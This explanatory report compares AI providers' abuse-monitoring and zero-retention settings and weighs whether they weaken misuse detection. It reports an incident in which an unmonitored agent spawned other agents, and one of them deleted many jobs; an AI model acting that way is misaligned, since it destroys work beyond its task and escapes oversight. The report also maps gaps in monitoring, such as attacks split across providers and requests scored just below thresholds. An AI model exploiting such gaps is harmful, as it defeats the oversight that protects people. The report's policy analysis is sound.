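# Whether reduced or opt-out abuse monitoring weakens an AI provider's ability to detect misuse

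## How providers watch for misuse, and why some customers ask them to stop

Abuse monitoring is everything an AI provider does to notice use that breaks its rules, such as writing malware, running a fraud or making sexual images of children. Some of it happens while the model is answering, and the rest happens afterwards, using stored prompts and answers that a provider usually keeps for about 30 days. Many business customers, who use the models through a programming interface (an API) or a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, can have the monitoring that relies on stored records reduced or switched off. The question is whether a provider that agrees to this gets worse at catching misuse, and by how much.

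Suppose a large bank's staff want to use Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on work that involves client records. By default, Anthropic requires that model's prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes talks about this requirement with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. These firms told Anthropic that they must notify all their own customers and update contracts when they take on another company to store sensitive data, and that strict rules govern who may see some of the material.

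These customers did not object to detection itself. Many already monitor their own staff, and they have a reason to want outside monitoring as well, because a thief who steals a bank's login can use the model in the bank's name. Anthropic has seen such thefts among its business customers and says they are hard to spot without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Wells Fargo asked to keep the logs in its own environment, under its own encryption keys, with Anthropic running the detection.

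### From request to suspension

Providers differ in the details, but the process has roughly the same order everywhere.

| Stage | What it works on | Does it need stored text? |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time check | The text of one request and its answer | No |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, answers and classifier results | This is the store |
| Cross-request detection | Classifier results from many requests, or the text of many requests | Only when it compares the text itself |
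| Human review | Flagged prompts and answers | Yes |
| Warning, suspension or report | A finding, and a way to reach the account holder | Not to act, but often to show the evidence later |

The real-time check uses classifiers, models that score text for signs of a given kind of misuse. At Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, classifiers sort prompts and answers into categories of harm and assign each a severity level. A filter then blocks whatever exceeds the configured threshold. Microsoft stores no prompts or answers in the classifiers. A request can include earlier turns of the same conversation, so the check may cover more than one question, but it doesn't cover a user's earlier sessions or other accounts.

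Providers differ in which requests they log. OpenAI records prompts, answers and classifier results in an abuse-monitoring log and keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. For most of its own models, Google logs a customer's prompts only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity, and then keeps them for up to 90 days. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through a service named Bedrock, and what it keeps depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps only flagged traffic from most OpenAI models but all traffic from Claude Fable 5. An analyst reviewing a log of only flagged requests can identify false alarms but cannot find misuse that the classifiers missed.

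Cross-request detection finds misuse by analysing many requests, sessions or accounts together. Some of it uses metadata, such as account, time and volume, and derived scores, which are classifier results kept without the text that was classified. Microsoft's system looks at how often a customer's traffic triggers the classifiers, how severe the flagged content is, and whether there are signs of intent such as repeated jailbreaking (wording a prompt so that the model ignores its safety training). In an earlier version of its Bedrock documentation, AWS said it used classifier metrics to identify recurring behaviour without storing prompts or giving people access to them.

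Scores can miss misuse that shows up only when separate conversations are compared, though. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an ordinary system administrator, and if both get low scores, adding them together reveals little. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder case, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic presents this as a reason to store prompts, but derived scores might well catch it too if enough of the variations trip a classifier.

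In human review, a person reads flagged content and decides whether it is misuse. Microsoft first has an AI model check a sample of the flagged text for misuse, and brings in an employee when the model's confidence is too low or the model is unavailable. The employee uses a specially secured computer and needs a manager's approval for access. For Azure OpenAI resources in the European Economic Area, the reviewer must also be located there. This review requires stored text because it happens after the request has ended. Microsoft warns customers who opt out of human review that detection "may be less accurate", but does not say by how much.

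Providers mostly respond to a confirmed finding by writing to the customer. Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. AWS writes to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not reply. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, so a single bad prompt may not trigger a warning. US law also requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and AWS may send such reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

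Bans are sometimes wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026, or about one reversal for every nine or ten appeals. The totals do not separate businesses from consumers, so they do not show the error rate among customers like the bank. Because some bans are overturned, both a provider and an innocent customer might want the evidence kept long enough for someone to review it.

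### Training, storing, reading and checking

Discussions of AI and privacy tend to run together four promises that a provider can make separately.

A company's promise not to train on customer data does not prevent it from storing that data. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for the API by default. Google also does not train on customer data without permission, but its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes further steps that customers must take if they want nothing stored.

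Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to keep prompts or answers after it has served the request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review them, according to a footnote in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic keeps classifier results for its ZDR customers, and can keep their content where it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

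Storing text is also different from letting staff read it. AWS's *Data retention* describes Bedrock modes in which AWS stores nothing, follows the storage policy of the particular model, or lets its employees review what it has stored. A customer can write a rule that accepts storage and forbids human review, but it then can't use Claude Fable 5, which requires permission for review. Such a rule doesn't prohibit automated monitoring, which still has to process readable text to find anything in it.

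Providers still check ZDR traffic for misuse, and arrangements with no checks at all are much rarer. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, when Anthropic lets a customer use its most capable models with ZDR, only the storage and review of data change. The usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to all traffic. OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers examine each interaction individually. Microsoft and OpenAI also offer modified abuse monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring log. Under Microsoft's version, Microsoft may still run automated review of prompts and answers as they pass through, and may restrict a customer whose traffic points to severe or recurring abuse. Customers who want the content filters partly or fully off must apply to Microsoft separately.

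A classifier therefore still runs on every request from a bank with zero retention, and the bank can still lose its account. But the provider no longer stores the text of the requests, so its staff can't review them and it can't compare the text of one request with another.

### Why customers ask for less

Some customers have to ask for an exemption, or believe they do. Microsoft designed its exemption partly for firms that "don't have the right to permit" it to store and review their prompts. The bank is one example, since its contracts with clients may limit which outside companies hold their records. Many suppliers of business software are in the same position, because they send other firms' data to the model and have made promises about where it goes.

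Attorney-client privilege keeps communications between lawyer and client out of the other side's hands in court, but lawyers worry that an opponent could try to obtain copies held on a third party's server. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that privilege did not protect a defendant's chats with Claude, according to a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The firm treats the decision as one about consumer AI tools, so the ruling does not settle whether privilege would cover a law firm's chats under a business contract with zero retention. It still gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer that no copy exists.

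Customers often cite health and financial rules in these negotiations, but some of those rules support their case better than others. Anthropic's customers said that only certain trained and cleared people may see drug-safety reports and non-public information, which is an objection more to outside reviewers than to storage. For US patient data, the legal case for ZDR is weaker than customers often assume. Anthropic's *API and data retention* directs organisations that handle such data to an arrangement designed for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and says they do not also need ZDR. A hospital may still want ZDR out of caution or because of its own policies, but that is a preference about risk that it could weigh against other considerations.

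Some customers may not object to abuse-monitoring logs but need data residency, meaning their data must stay in a given country or region. OpenAI can store content in Europe, Japan, India and several other places, but for any region outside the United States it requires the customer to get approval for abuse-monitoring controls and sign an amendment on retention. A German manufacturer that only wanted its files kept in Europe can therefore end up with the same reduced logging as a bank that pushed for it.

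Providers usually don't reduce monitoring just because a customer asks. OpenAI approves each customer, attaches further requirements, and holds the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules. Microsoft considers only customers that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. Anthropic decides organisation by organisation. Google is the main exception. By default, it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models. AWS lets customers choose their own retention mode, but blocks any model that requires a mode they have not allowed. Zero retention on such a model requires approval, which is given in coordination with the model's developer.

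So most customers without logs are firms that the provider has had some chance to look at. This supports exemptions if the concern is the firm's own intentions, but it is less reassuring if the concern is a stolen login or the thousands of strangers who may use a product the firm has built on the model.

### Where the views divide

Anthropic argues that stored records are necessary because the most sophisticated attacks spread across many requests. Since June 2026 it has required 30-day retention by default for its most capable models. A second view is that opting out weakens detection only slightly, since the real-time checks continue, or that confidentiality is worth any loss of detection. A third view is that automated systems can look for misuse across requests without the provider holding readable customer content. OpenAI is building Private Safety Processing (PSP) on that principle,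 and Anthropic has since adopted much of the same approach in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which came out of its talks with the banks.

These views differ on four points. The first is how much serious misuse shows only across many requests. The second is how far real-time checks, metadata and derived scores can make up for missing text. The third is how much it matters if a provider cannot search past use. For example, it may learn of a new kind of attack in March and want to know who was already using it in February, but have kept nothing from that month. The fourth is whether the customer can take the provider's place by holding the records and answering the alerts, even when the person receiving the alerts is the one misusing the model.

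## What each setting keeps and what it removes

All four disagreements depend on what a provider still holds after a customer opts out, which a setting's name doesn't reliably indicate. Under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for two years. Under its setting of the same name, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse but generally no other prompts or answers. Google applies the term even when prompts and answers are logged for 30 days, reasoning that the log sits in the customer's own cloud environment and Google's staff have no right to read it.

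The table gives the terms as of early December 2026. "Text" means prompts and answers, and CSAM is child sexual abuse material. Providers seldom describe their cross-request detection in detail, so that column lists the material that would be available for it.

| Setting | Real-time checks | Stored text | Derived scores and metadata | Cross-request detection | Provider's human review | Exceptions | Who may use it |
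|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: default | Yes | Up to 30 days | Yes | Text and scores | Yes | Longer for legal or safety reasons | Any customer |
| OpenAI: modified abuse monitoring, ZDR | Yes | None in the abuse-monitoring log | Probably | Scores at most | No | Images flagged as possible CSAM | Approved customers |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | Yes | Flagged text | Probably | Flagged text and scores | Flagged text | Images flagged as possible CSAM | Particular customers, at OpenAI's decision |
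| Microsoft: default | Yes | Text for human review | Yes | Scores, then samples of text | When automated review is unsure | Preview features may differ | Any customer |
| Microsoft: modified abuse monitoring | Yes | None for abuse monitoring | Probably | Scores | No | Microsoft may ask the customer to restore review | Approved customers with an account team or in an eligible programme |
| Anthropic: standard | Yes | 30 days | Yes | Text and scores | Flagged text | Flagged text for up to two years | Any customer; the default for covered models |
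| Anthropic: Legacy ZDR | Yes | None unless flagged | Yes | Scores and flagged text | Not stated | Flagged text for up to two years | Approved organisations, mostly on older models |
| AWS: `none` | Yes | None | Probably | Scores | No | Images flagged as possible CSAM | Any customer, on models that allow it |
| AWS: `default` | Yes | Depends on the model | Probably | Depends on the model | No | Images flagged as possible CSAM | Any customer |
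| AWS: `aws_review` | Yes | All Claude Fable text, up to 30 days | Probably | Text and scores | Flagged text | ZDR for some customers | Any customer; compulsory for Claude Fable |
| Google: most of its own models | Yes | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Not stated | Flagged prompts | Flagged prompts | No logging under a master agreement | Any customer |
| Google: Frontier Models | Yes | Up to 30 days | Anonymised fragments of text | Text and usage patterns | None under a master agreement | None stated | Users of one Gemini model |
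| Google: Advanced AI | Yes | 30 days | Not stated | Text | Flagged prompts | ZDR if the model's developer approves | Customers who accept an addendum |

### OpenAI

According to OpenAI, the default log contains customer content and metadata derived from it, "such as classifier outputs". Speech transcription, speech translation and text checks with OpenAI's moderation classifier leave no abuse-monitoring record, even for customers with no exemption.

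According to OpenAI, ZDR excludes customer content from this log "in the same way" as modified abuse monitoring. The two settings differ in how they treat application state, which is data that a feature stores for later use, such as the history of a conversation that a user wants to resume.

When a request to the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for generating answers, doesn't specify whether to store the response, the customer's setting determines what happens. Under modified abuse monitoring, OpenAI normally keeps the response for at least 30 days as application state. Under ZDR, it treats the request as an instruction not to store the response. The abuse-monitoring log omits the customer's text under both settings, and OpenAI does not describe any use of the application-state copy for finding misuse. The choice between the settings therefore matters more to a customer worried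 about a break-in or a court order than to someone looking for misuse in the log.

It is less clear whether classifier results stay in the log. This matters because they are the main evidence left for spotting a pattern. OpenAI's wording suggests that they do stay, since it describes the log as content plus derived metadata and excludes only "customer content". The August 2026 preview of Private Safety Processing also suggests this. When that system identifies a risk, OpenAI receives a signal indicating the type of activity, and OpenAI says its existing safety systems work similarly.

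Neither passage makes clear how long OpenAI keeps such signals for a ZDR customer, or whether it keeps scores for requests that no classifier flagged. Without those scores, an analyst could count an account's flagged requests but couldn't notice a long run of requests that each scored just below the threshold for a flag.

An approved customer can apply a control to its whole organisation or to individual projects, and can switch it off for a single project, which restores the ordinary log there. A bank could use ZDR for work on client records and keep the 30-day log on for a public chatbot, where strangers write the prompts. So you can't tell how much of a company's traffic is outside the log just from knowing that it has ZDR.

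Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can also notify a particular customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring. It does this only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then store whatever its classifiers flag in the customer's use of those models and have staff read it. Retention of unflagged requests doesn't change.

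How well this works depends on who is misusing the model. If a thief is using a bank's login, the notice goes to the bank, and the thief may carry on unaware while evidence builds up. If the customer itself is running a fraud, the notice alerts it, and it can stop or switch providers. In both cases, OpenAI starts storing text only after something else raises suspicion, such as a classifier result, odd metadata or an outside tip.

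OpenAI can also impose Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which does not require a severe risk. After giving written notice, it keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. For the Responses API and a newer Decisions API, OpenAI says it may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, which is less than the full default log. OpenAI can therefore decide to store text from a customer with ZDR, although the customer could stop using the model instead.

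### Microsoft

Microsoft's abuse-monitoring system doesn't store the text that its AI model reviews. For human review, Microsoft keeps prompts and answers in a separate store, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. Reviewers look up individual requests there only if the system has flagged them or they belong to a potentially abusive pattern. In its description of the store, Microsoft doesn't say how long it keeps text there or whether the store also holds unflagged text.

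Customers must apply to turn monitoring off, and Microsoft warns that some advanced models may have stricter criteria. An approved customer can confirm the change in the settings of its Azure resource, which will include "ContentLogging" with the value "false". This entry does not appear while logging is on.

Under the exemption, Microsoft stores no text for abuse monitoring, but its automated review of passing traffic can still lead it to restrict a customer for "recurring" abuse. To recognise abuse as recurring, Microsoft has to keep some information from one request to the next, presumably a score or a count.

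Microsoft may also ask such a customer to turn human review back on, to reduce the risk of throttling or suspension later. Microsoft needs the customer's agreement for this, whereas OpenAI can impose Safety Retention without it. But a customer that refuses Microsoft's request is more likely to lose access.

Microsoft's note that detection "may be less accurate" without human review first applied to OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft kept the wording when it extended the note to all "Azure Direct Models", a group that includes OpenAI's.

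Without reviewers to settle the cases where its software isn't confident, Microsoft can act on a doubtful finding and sometimes restrict an innocent customer, or ignore it and sometimes miss real abuse. Right after the note, Microsoft advises customers to be ready to answer a notification so that they don't lose service, which suggests it had false alarms in mind at least as much as missed abuse. The note is good evidence that human review contributes to accuracy, but it doesn't address what Microsoft loses by being unable to compare the text of separate requests.

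If Microsoft also lets such a customer turn the content filters fully off, no filter blocks a harmful prompt and no employee can read it afterwards. The only remaining check is the automated review that Microsoft says it "may" conduct. This is probably the lightest monitoring any of the five providers describes, and only customers Microsoft has vetted can get it.

When a customer uses Claude on Azure through Microsoft's Foundry platform, Anthropic processes the data under its own retention terms, so none of the above applies.

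### Anthropic

Anthropic's standard setting keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. Its control panel labels 30-day retention as the standard choice. When the covered-model rule took effect in June 2026, Anthropic also told organisations without ZDR that nothing would change for them, which makes sense only if it was already storing their text. One passage in the documentation says that conversation content "is not retained by default" except with covered models, but it seems to be about how much each API feature has to store to work.

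Anthropic now calls its older zero-retention arrangement Legacy ZDR, to distinguish it from the version under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The exemption does not carry over to a second organisation that a customer sets up under the same account.

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. That is about 24 times as long as it keeps an ordinary customer's unflagged text. OpenAI's ZDR has no such exception for text, so OpenAI would have to place the customer under Safety Retention before it could keep flagged text.

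Legacy ZDR therefore deprives Anthropic of less data than its name implies. Anthropic can keep a request that a classifier flags, along with any earlier turns of the conversation that the request contains. Several flagged requests from one account could add up to a readable record over months. Anthropic can't recover text from earlier sessions that no classifier flagged. It has only the classifier results for those, so the arrangement is weakest against misuse made up of requests that each look innocent.

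Anthropic has designated six covered models so far: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, version 5.1 of each in August, and version 5.2 of each in November. The Mythos models go only to approved partners. Anthropic automatically deletes text from all six after the required 30 days, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep more. If an organisation with Legacy ZDR tries to use Claude Fable 5, the API normally returns an error.

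But the organisation can turn on 30-day retention in one workspace and keep ZDR in the others. The bank from the earlier example could use Claude Fable 5 for general programming in the workspace with retention, and an older Claude model for client records in a workspace with ZDR.

According to Anthropic, no staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible organisations can add a customer-managed key.

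Anthropic says Claude Fable is one of the models that need stored records, but some businesses currently use it with ZDR, which leaves Anthropic without those records. Anthropic offers this to eligible customers for a limited time, for their own internal applications, as a transition to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the monitoring records themselves. Anthropic can withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse. Limiting it to internal applications excludes most of the unknown users who might reach the model through a public product. But Anthropic also lets certain products built on Claude extend the option to their own business customers, whose users are one step further from anyone Anthropic has examined.

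### Amazon Bedrock

On Bedrock, customers set the maximum retention they will accept, and AWS lists the minimum each model requires. From strictest to most permissive, the modes are `none` (no storage), `default` (the model's own policy) and `aws_review` (storage with possible human review). An even more permissive mode from an earlier policy let AWS share content with the model's developer. AWS no longer does this, and it treats customers who still have that mode as if they had chosen `aws_review`.

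Even in a permissive mode, what AWS stores depends on the model. In a project set to `aws_review`, for example, AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, because that model permits zero retention. It keeps traffic from most OpenAI models for up to 30 days, but only if a classifier flags it. It keeps all traffic from Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, and AWS employees may review flagged traffic.

A mode applies only in the AWS Region where it is set, so a company that chooses `none` to avoid storage gets each model's default when it starts work in another Region. A customer can also ask AWS not to store a response for later use, but AWS warns that it may still keep a copy for safety review, which the customer can't retrieve. Only `none` prevents AWS from keeping that copy. Large organisations can write a policy that stops anyone in the company from choosing another mode.

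When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to let it share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. AWS changed its terms within months, and it now keeps the text within its own systems and carries out the review that Anthropic requires. If a customer allows AWS to spread requests over several Regions, the text stays in whichever Region processed it.

Keeping the text at AWS is better for confidentiality, but it divides the evidence. If someone splits an attack between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company has only part of the text, and neither can combine the parts without the other's help. In an earlier version of its terms, AWS said it might share anonymised classifier metrics with developers. Such metrics could show a general rise in some kind of abuse, but presumably not that two accounts belong to the same person. Azure has a similar division, since Microsoft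 does not make its customers' prompts available to OpenAI. So even with full retention at every provider, cross-request detection can miss links between requests sent to different companies.

For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS gives zero data retention (ZDR) through 31 December 2026 to customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. After that date, it plans to keep all of these customers' traffic for up to 30 days as well. It intends to add features including customer-managed keys and storage in the customer's own account.

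### Google

Google has three sets of terms, and which one applies depends on the model a customer uses. Under two of them, Google logs both prompts and answers from flagged traffic. Under the third, which covers most of Google's own models, it mentions storing only prompts, so a reviewer may see what somebody asked for without seeing whether the model provided it.

An earlier version of Google Cloud's terms included a form that customers without a master agreement could use to request an exemption from this logging. If Google approved the request, it would store no prompts from that account. The current terms no longer include the form. A small company that signed up online therefore has no published way to opt out of prompt logging, while a large one is exempt because of the kind of contract it signed. The exemption doesn't depend on the company's line of work or its record of past violations.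 Providers that approve exemptions case by case have a chance to ask about both.

A second set of terms covers what Google calls Frontier Models, currently only the version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may log all prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's cloud environment. It analyses usage patterns and turns the text into "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words or characters that software can compare to find passages that largely match. They could plausibly reveal that someone had sent many near-copies of one prompt, as in best-of-N jailbreaking, though Google doesn't explain how it uses them.

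If the customer has a master agreement, Google is not allowed to have people review these logs, and Google says the logs then meet ZDR standards. Google uses the term more loosely than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it stores the text for up to 30 days. It also does not encrypt the logs with customer-managed keys, so the customer can't block Google's systems from accessing them. Storing the text helps Google detect misuse because its software can still compare the text of many requests, which OpenAI's ordinary ZDR rules out.

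The strictest terms apply to other developers' models that Google designates as Advanced AI. These models include all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs every prompt and answer and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Automated tools from Google and the developers search the logs, and Google employees may assess flagged prompts. An administrator must accept an addendum for each project before anyone can use these models. Customers can get zero data retention only on particular models and with the developer's approval. For other partner and open models, Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default.

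It is unclear whether Anthropic receives any of this text. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google's statement may be out of date, since AWS had a similar rule at launch and dropped it. Another possible explanation is that Google's cloud offers Claude in two forms, one managed by Google and one in which Anthropic processes the data itself. A customer who cares about this would have to get the answer in its contract.

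### What no setting removes

Even the strictest settings make an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and its policy is to keep flagged images for review under ZDR, modified abuse monitoring and Private Retention. AWS may store and review a flagged image, but only to decide whether it is CSAM.

These exceptions are narrow. OpenAI's covers images, so it would not preserve a written conversation in which somebody plans to abuse a child. A classifier could still block that conversation or send an alert, but under ZDR OpenAI would normally have no text to review. Still, the exceptions show that customers who insist on zero retention can accept some storage and human review, at least where the law requires providers to report what they find.

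Legal orders can also override the settings. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to keep data longer than usual where the law requires, and Anthropic states that this applies to ZDR customers.

Account records also remain. In its terms on where it stores data, OpenAI separates customer content from "system data", which includes account information, billing details and usage statistics. An investigator should therefore still be able to see who pays for a ZDR account and how heavily they use it. System data also includes the templates that customers write to make the model answer in a fixed format. A template with fields for a target's name, employer and password could point to misuse, although most templates are ordinary.

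### Features that store text under ZDR

Zero data retention (ZDR) covers less than many customers may assume, because some features have to store data. A customer who uses one of these features with ZDR on can leave text with the provider for days or indefinitely.

| Provider | Feature | How long the data can stay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Assistants and their conversation threads | Indefinitely, unless the customer deletes them |
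| OpenAI | Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Anthropic | Batches of requests for later processing | 29 days |
| Anthropic | Running code in a container | Up to 30 days |
| Google | Answers that draw on Google Search | Up to 3 days |
| Google | Answers that draw on Google Maps | 30 days |
| Google | Deep Research sessions | 7 days |

Providers differ in whether they stop a customer from accidentally using features its data arrangement doesn't cover. If an organisation with Anthropic's HIPAA arrangement tries to run code in one of Anthropic's containers, the API rejects the request. If the organisation has Legacy ZDR, Anthropic generally allows the request and treats it as a choice to step outside the arrangement. Customers can easily miss that they are making this choice, because recent versions of Anthropic's web search tool run code to filter results and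 so fall outside ZDR unless the customer turns the filtering off. Bedrock is stricter in at least one respect, because under the `none` setting AWS rejects any request to store a response.

Caching, which avoids reprocessing long text that a customer sends repeatedly, can also leave customer data stored. OpenAI may hold encrypted numerical representations of a prompt on the machine that processed it for up to 24 hours. Google keeps similar data in memory and, for some models, writes it to disk by default when memory runs out. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from prompt logging but may still have to turn off caching to reach zero retention.

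None of these stores is a good substitute for an abuse-monitoring log. Each covers only the customers who use a particular feature, and a careful attacker could avoid that feature. Some would be useless to an investigator, such as the search queries that Google keeps for up to three days, which are not associated with any customer. The providers say these stores serve the feature or the customer, and do not mention searching them for misuse.

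## The case that stored records are necessary

Anthropic made the fullest case for stored records when it stopped letting customers use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with zero data retention (ZDR). The rule took effect on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, prompts and answers would be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The change affected only organisations with ZDR, which had to accept storage or do without the new models, whether they used Claude directly or through AWS, Google or Microsoft.

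### From scattered requests to stored records

Anthropic doesn't number its premises, but its argument comes to this:

1. Some serious misuse takes place over many requests.
2. Checks that examine one request at a time cannot detect it.
3. Missing it does more harm when the model is more capable.
4. For the most capable models, therefore, records of past requests have to exist for some time.

Anthropic gives three examples of misuse that spans many requests: best-of-N jailbreaking, which uses hundreds of near-identical prompts; spying by states; and data extortion, in which criminals steal an organisation's files and demand payment not to publish them. A spying campaign can involve many small jobs that people also do for innocent reasons, such as listing a company's servers, writing a login script and sorting documents. Anthropic says such campaigns "only surface" when its classifiers can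 look across many requests.

The premise about single-request checks is almost a matter of logic. If the only sign of an attack is the connection between Monday's request and Thursday's, a system that has kept nothing from Monday can't detect the attack on Thursday, however good its classifier is. OpenAI also accepts that some risks appear only across interactions, though it disagrees about what the provider has to store. The premise needs qualifying because a request can include earlier turns, so a real-time check may see a whole afternoon's work by one AI agent. It can't connect activity across separate sessions or accounts, which is the limitation Anthropic emphasised when it restated the argument in September 2026.

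Anthropic still allows ZDR on older Claude models, even though patterns across requests are just as hard to see with those models. The premise about capability explains why, since a spy who gets past the checks on a weaker model gains less from it. Anthropic reserves the "covered" label for models that are a substantial step up in areas such as software engineering, autonomous work and cybersecurity.

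Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic still stores records for Fable, although the safeguards might seem to make this less necessary. It says the safeguards are what allow it to offer the model widely at all, and that it is being deliberately cautious by also looking for patterns of misuse. Presumably it wants a way to notice if the safeguards fail.

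### Stolen accounts, runaway agents and copied models

A bank with ZDR has more reason to care about Anthropic's later statements than about the June examples, which involve people who set out to do harm. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its own models, also discusses attackers who take over a customer's account or API key. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), these attackers turn the model against the customer's own systems, data, staff or clients, and Anthropic caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

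The blogger considers this the "more grounded" part of the argument and compares it to keeping security logs, an ordinary practice because a single event seldom reveals a campaign. Vetting customers before granting them ZDR does nothing to stop such thefts.

In September, Anthropic added the danger that AI agents do something destructive on their own. In one of its own incidents, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People noticed the damage without a log. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record to check.

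Distillation fits the first premise especially well, although Anthropic doesn't mention it in the rule. In a distillation attack, somebody collects a model's answers without permission to train another model on them. According to the blogger's commentary, the Risk Report counts such an attack as successful only if it yields roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and improves the other model at high-risk tasks. Every one of those requests can look harmless. Metadata would show the volume, but a busy software company also sends many requests, and the text could help an analyst tell the two apart. Anthropic has both a commercial and a safety interest in detecting distillation, since it helps competitors.

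According to the commentary, limits on zero data retention (ZDR), stricter customer checks and defences against distillation also have a drawback. They make it harder to use a model without its safeguards, which makes stealing the model comparatively more attractive.

### What Anthropic expected to lose

Anthropic went ahead with its retention rule because it considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to its Risk Report as quoted by Axios. In the same report, it predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule and saw "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

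The prediction was at least partly right. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than expose its private questions. But the launch-day version of the rule, which lebovic shared in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, included supportive statements from the security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe. By September Stripe was looking forward to keeping the logs in its own AWS environment, so its support for monitoring didn't mean it wanted Anthropic to hold the text.

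A company that expects to lose business over a rule probably believes in it, so the passage is decent evidence that Anthropic is sincere, though weaker evidence that it is right. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the retention policy among the benefits Anthropic cites of its being a leading AI company. Anthropic cites these benefits to defend its decision to build such models at all, so it has a reason to present its safeguards favourably.

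The remark about competitors also suggests that a strict retention rule at one company could lead customers to switch to providers that offer zero retention. Anthropic would then lose even the real-time checks and classifier results it had for those customers, and the amount of use that anyone can examine across requests could fall.

### Limits on who may read the text

Anthropic tried to make storage more acceptable by restricting what it could do with the records. At launch, it promised to use them only for safety and not to train new Claude models on them. The launch also included a small group of approved reviewers, a tamper-proof access log and the option of customer-managed keys.

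Some of the other limits have since become looser, at least on paper.

| Limit | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When a person may read the text | After a flag for "potential serious harm", or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled process, "for example" after a flag for "potential harm" |
| What reviewers' tools allow | No exporting, copying or downloading | Not mentioned |
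| What stays after 30 days | Text in a safety investigation, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep | Text that automated systems have flagged, or that the law requires Anthropic to keep |

Most of these changes had appeared by July, in a version of Anthropic's page that didn't explain them. Dropping a sentence from a help page doesn't prove that anything changed in practice, and reviewers may still be unable to copy what they read. But a bank's lawyers can no longer point to a public promise on the subject. The words "for example" also mean that reviewers could read text for reasons Anthropic hasn't listed.

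The change to deletion matters more. Under the June version, Anthropic could keep text beyond 30 days only if it was part of an investigation or the law required it. The current version also lets Anthropic keep text that was automatically flagged. This fits the company's general practice of keeping flagged text for up to two years, but the 30-day limit now applies only to text that no classifier flags. Anthropic's separate list of covered models still has the narrower exception for investigations, so the two pages are not quite consistent.

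The June page also referred readers to a white paper, *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Data Retention and Review*, for the threats that prompted the rule and the controls on access. The current page doesn't mention the paper.

### Whether the records must be full text

If the premises are true, the provider has to keep some information from one request to the next, but not necessarily the complete prompt and answer. Anthropic already kept classifier results under ZDR and could keep flagged text too, so the June rule mainly added retention of text that no classifier had flagged.

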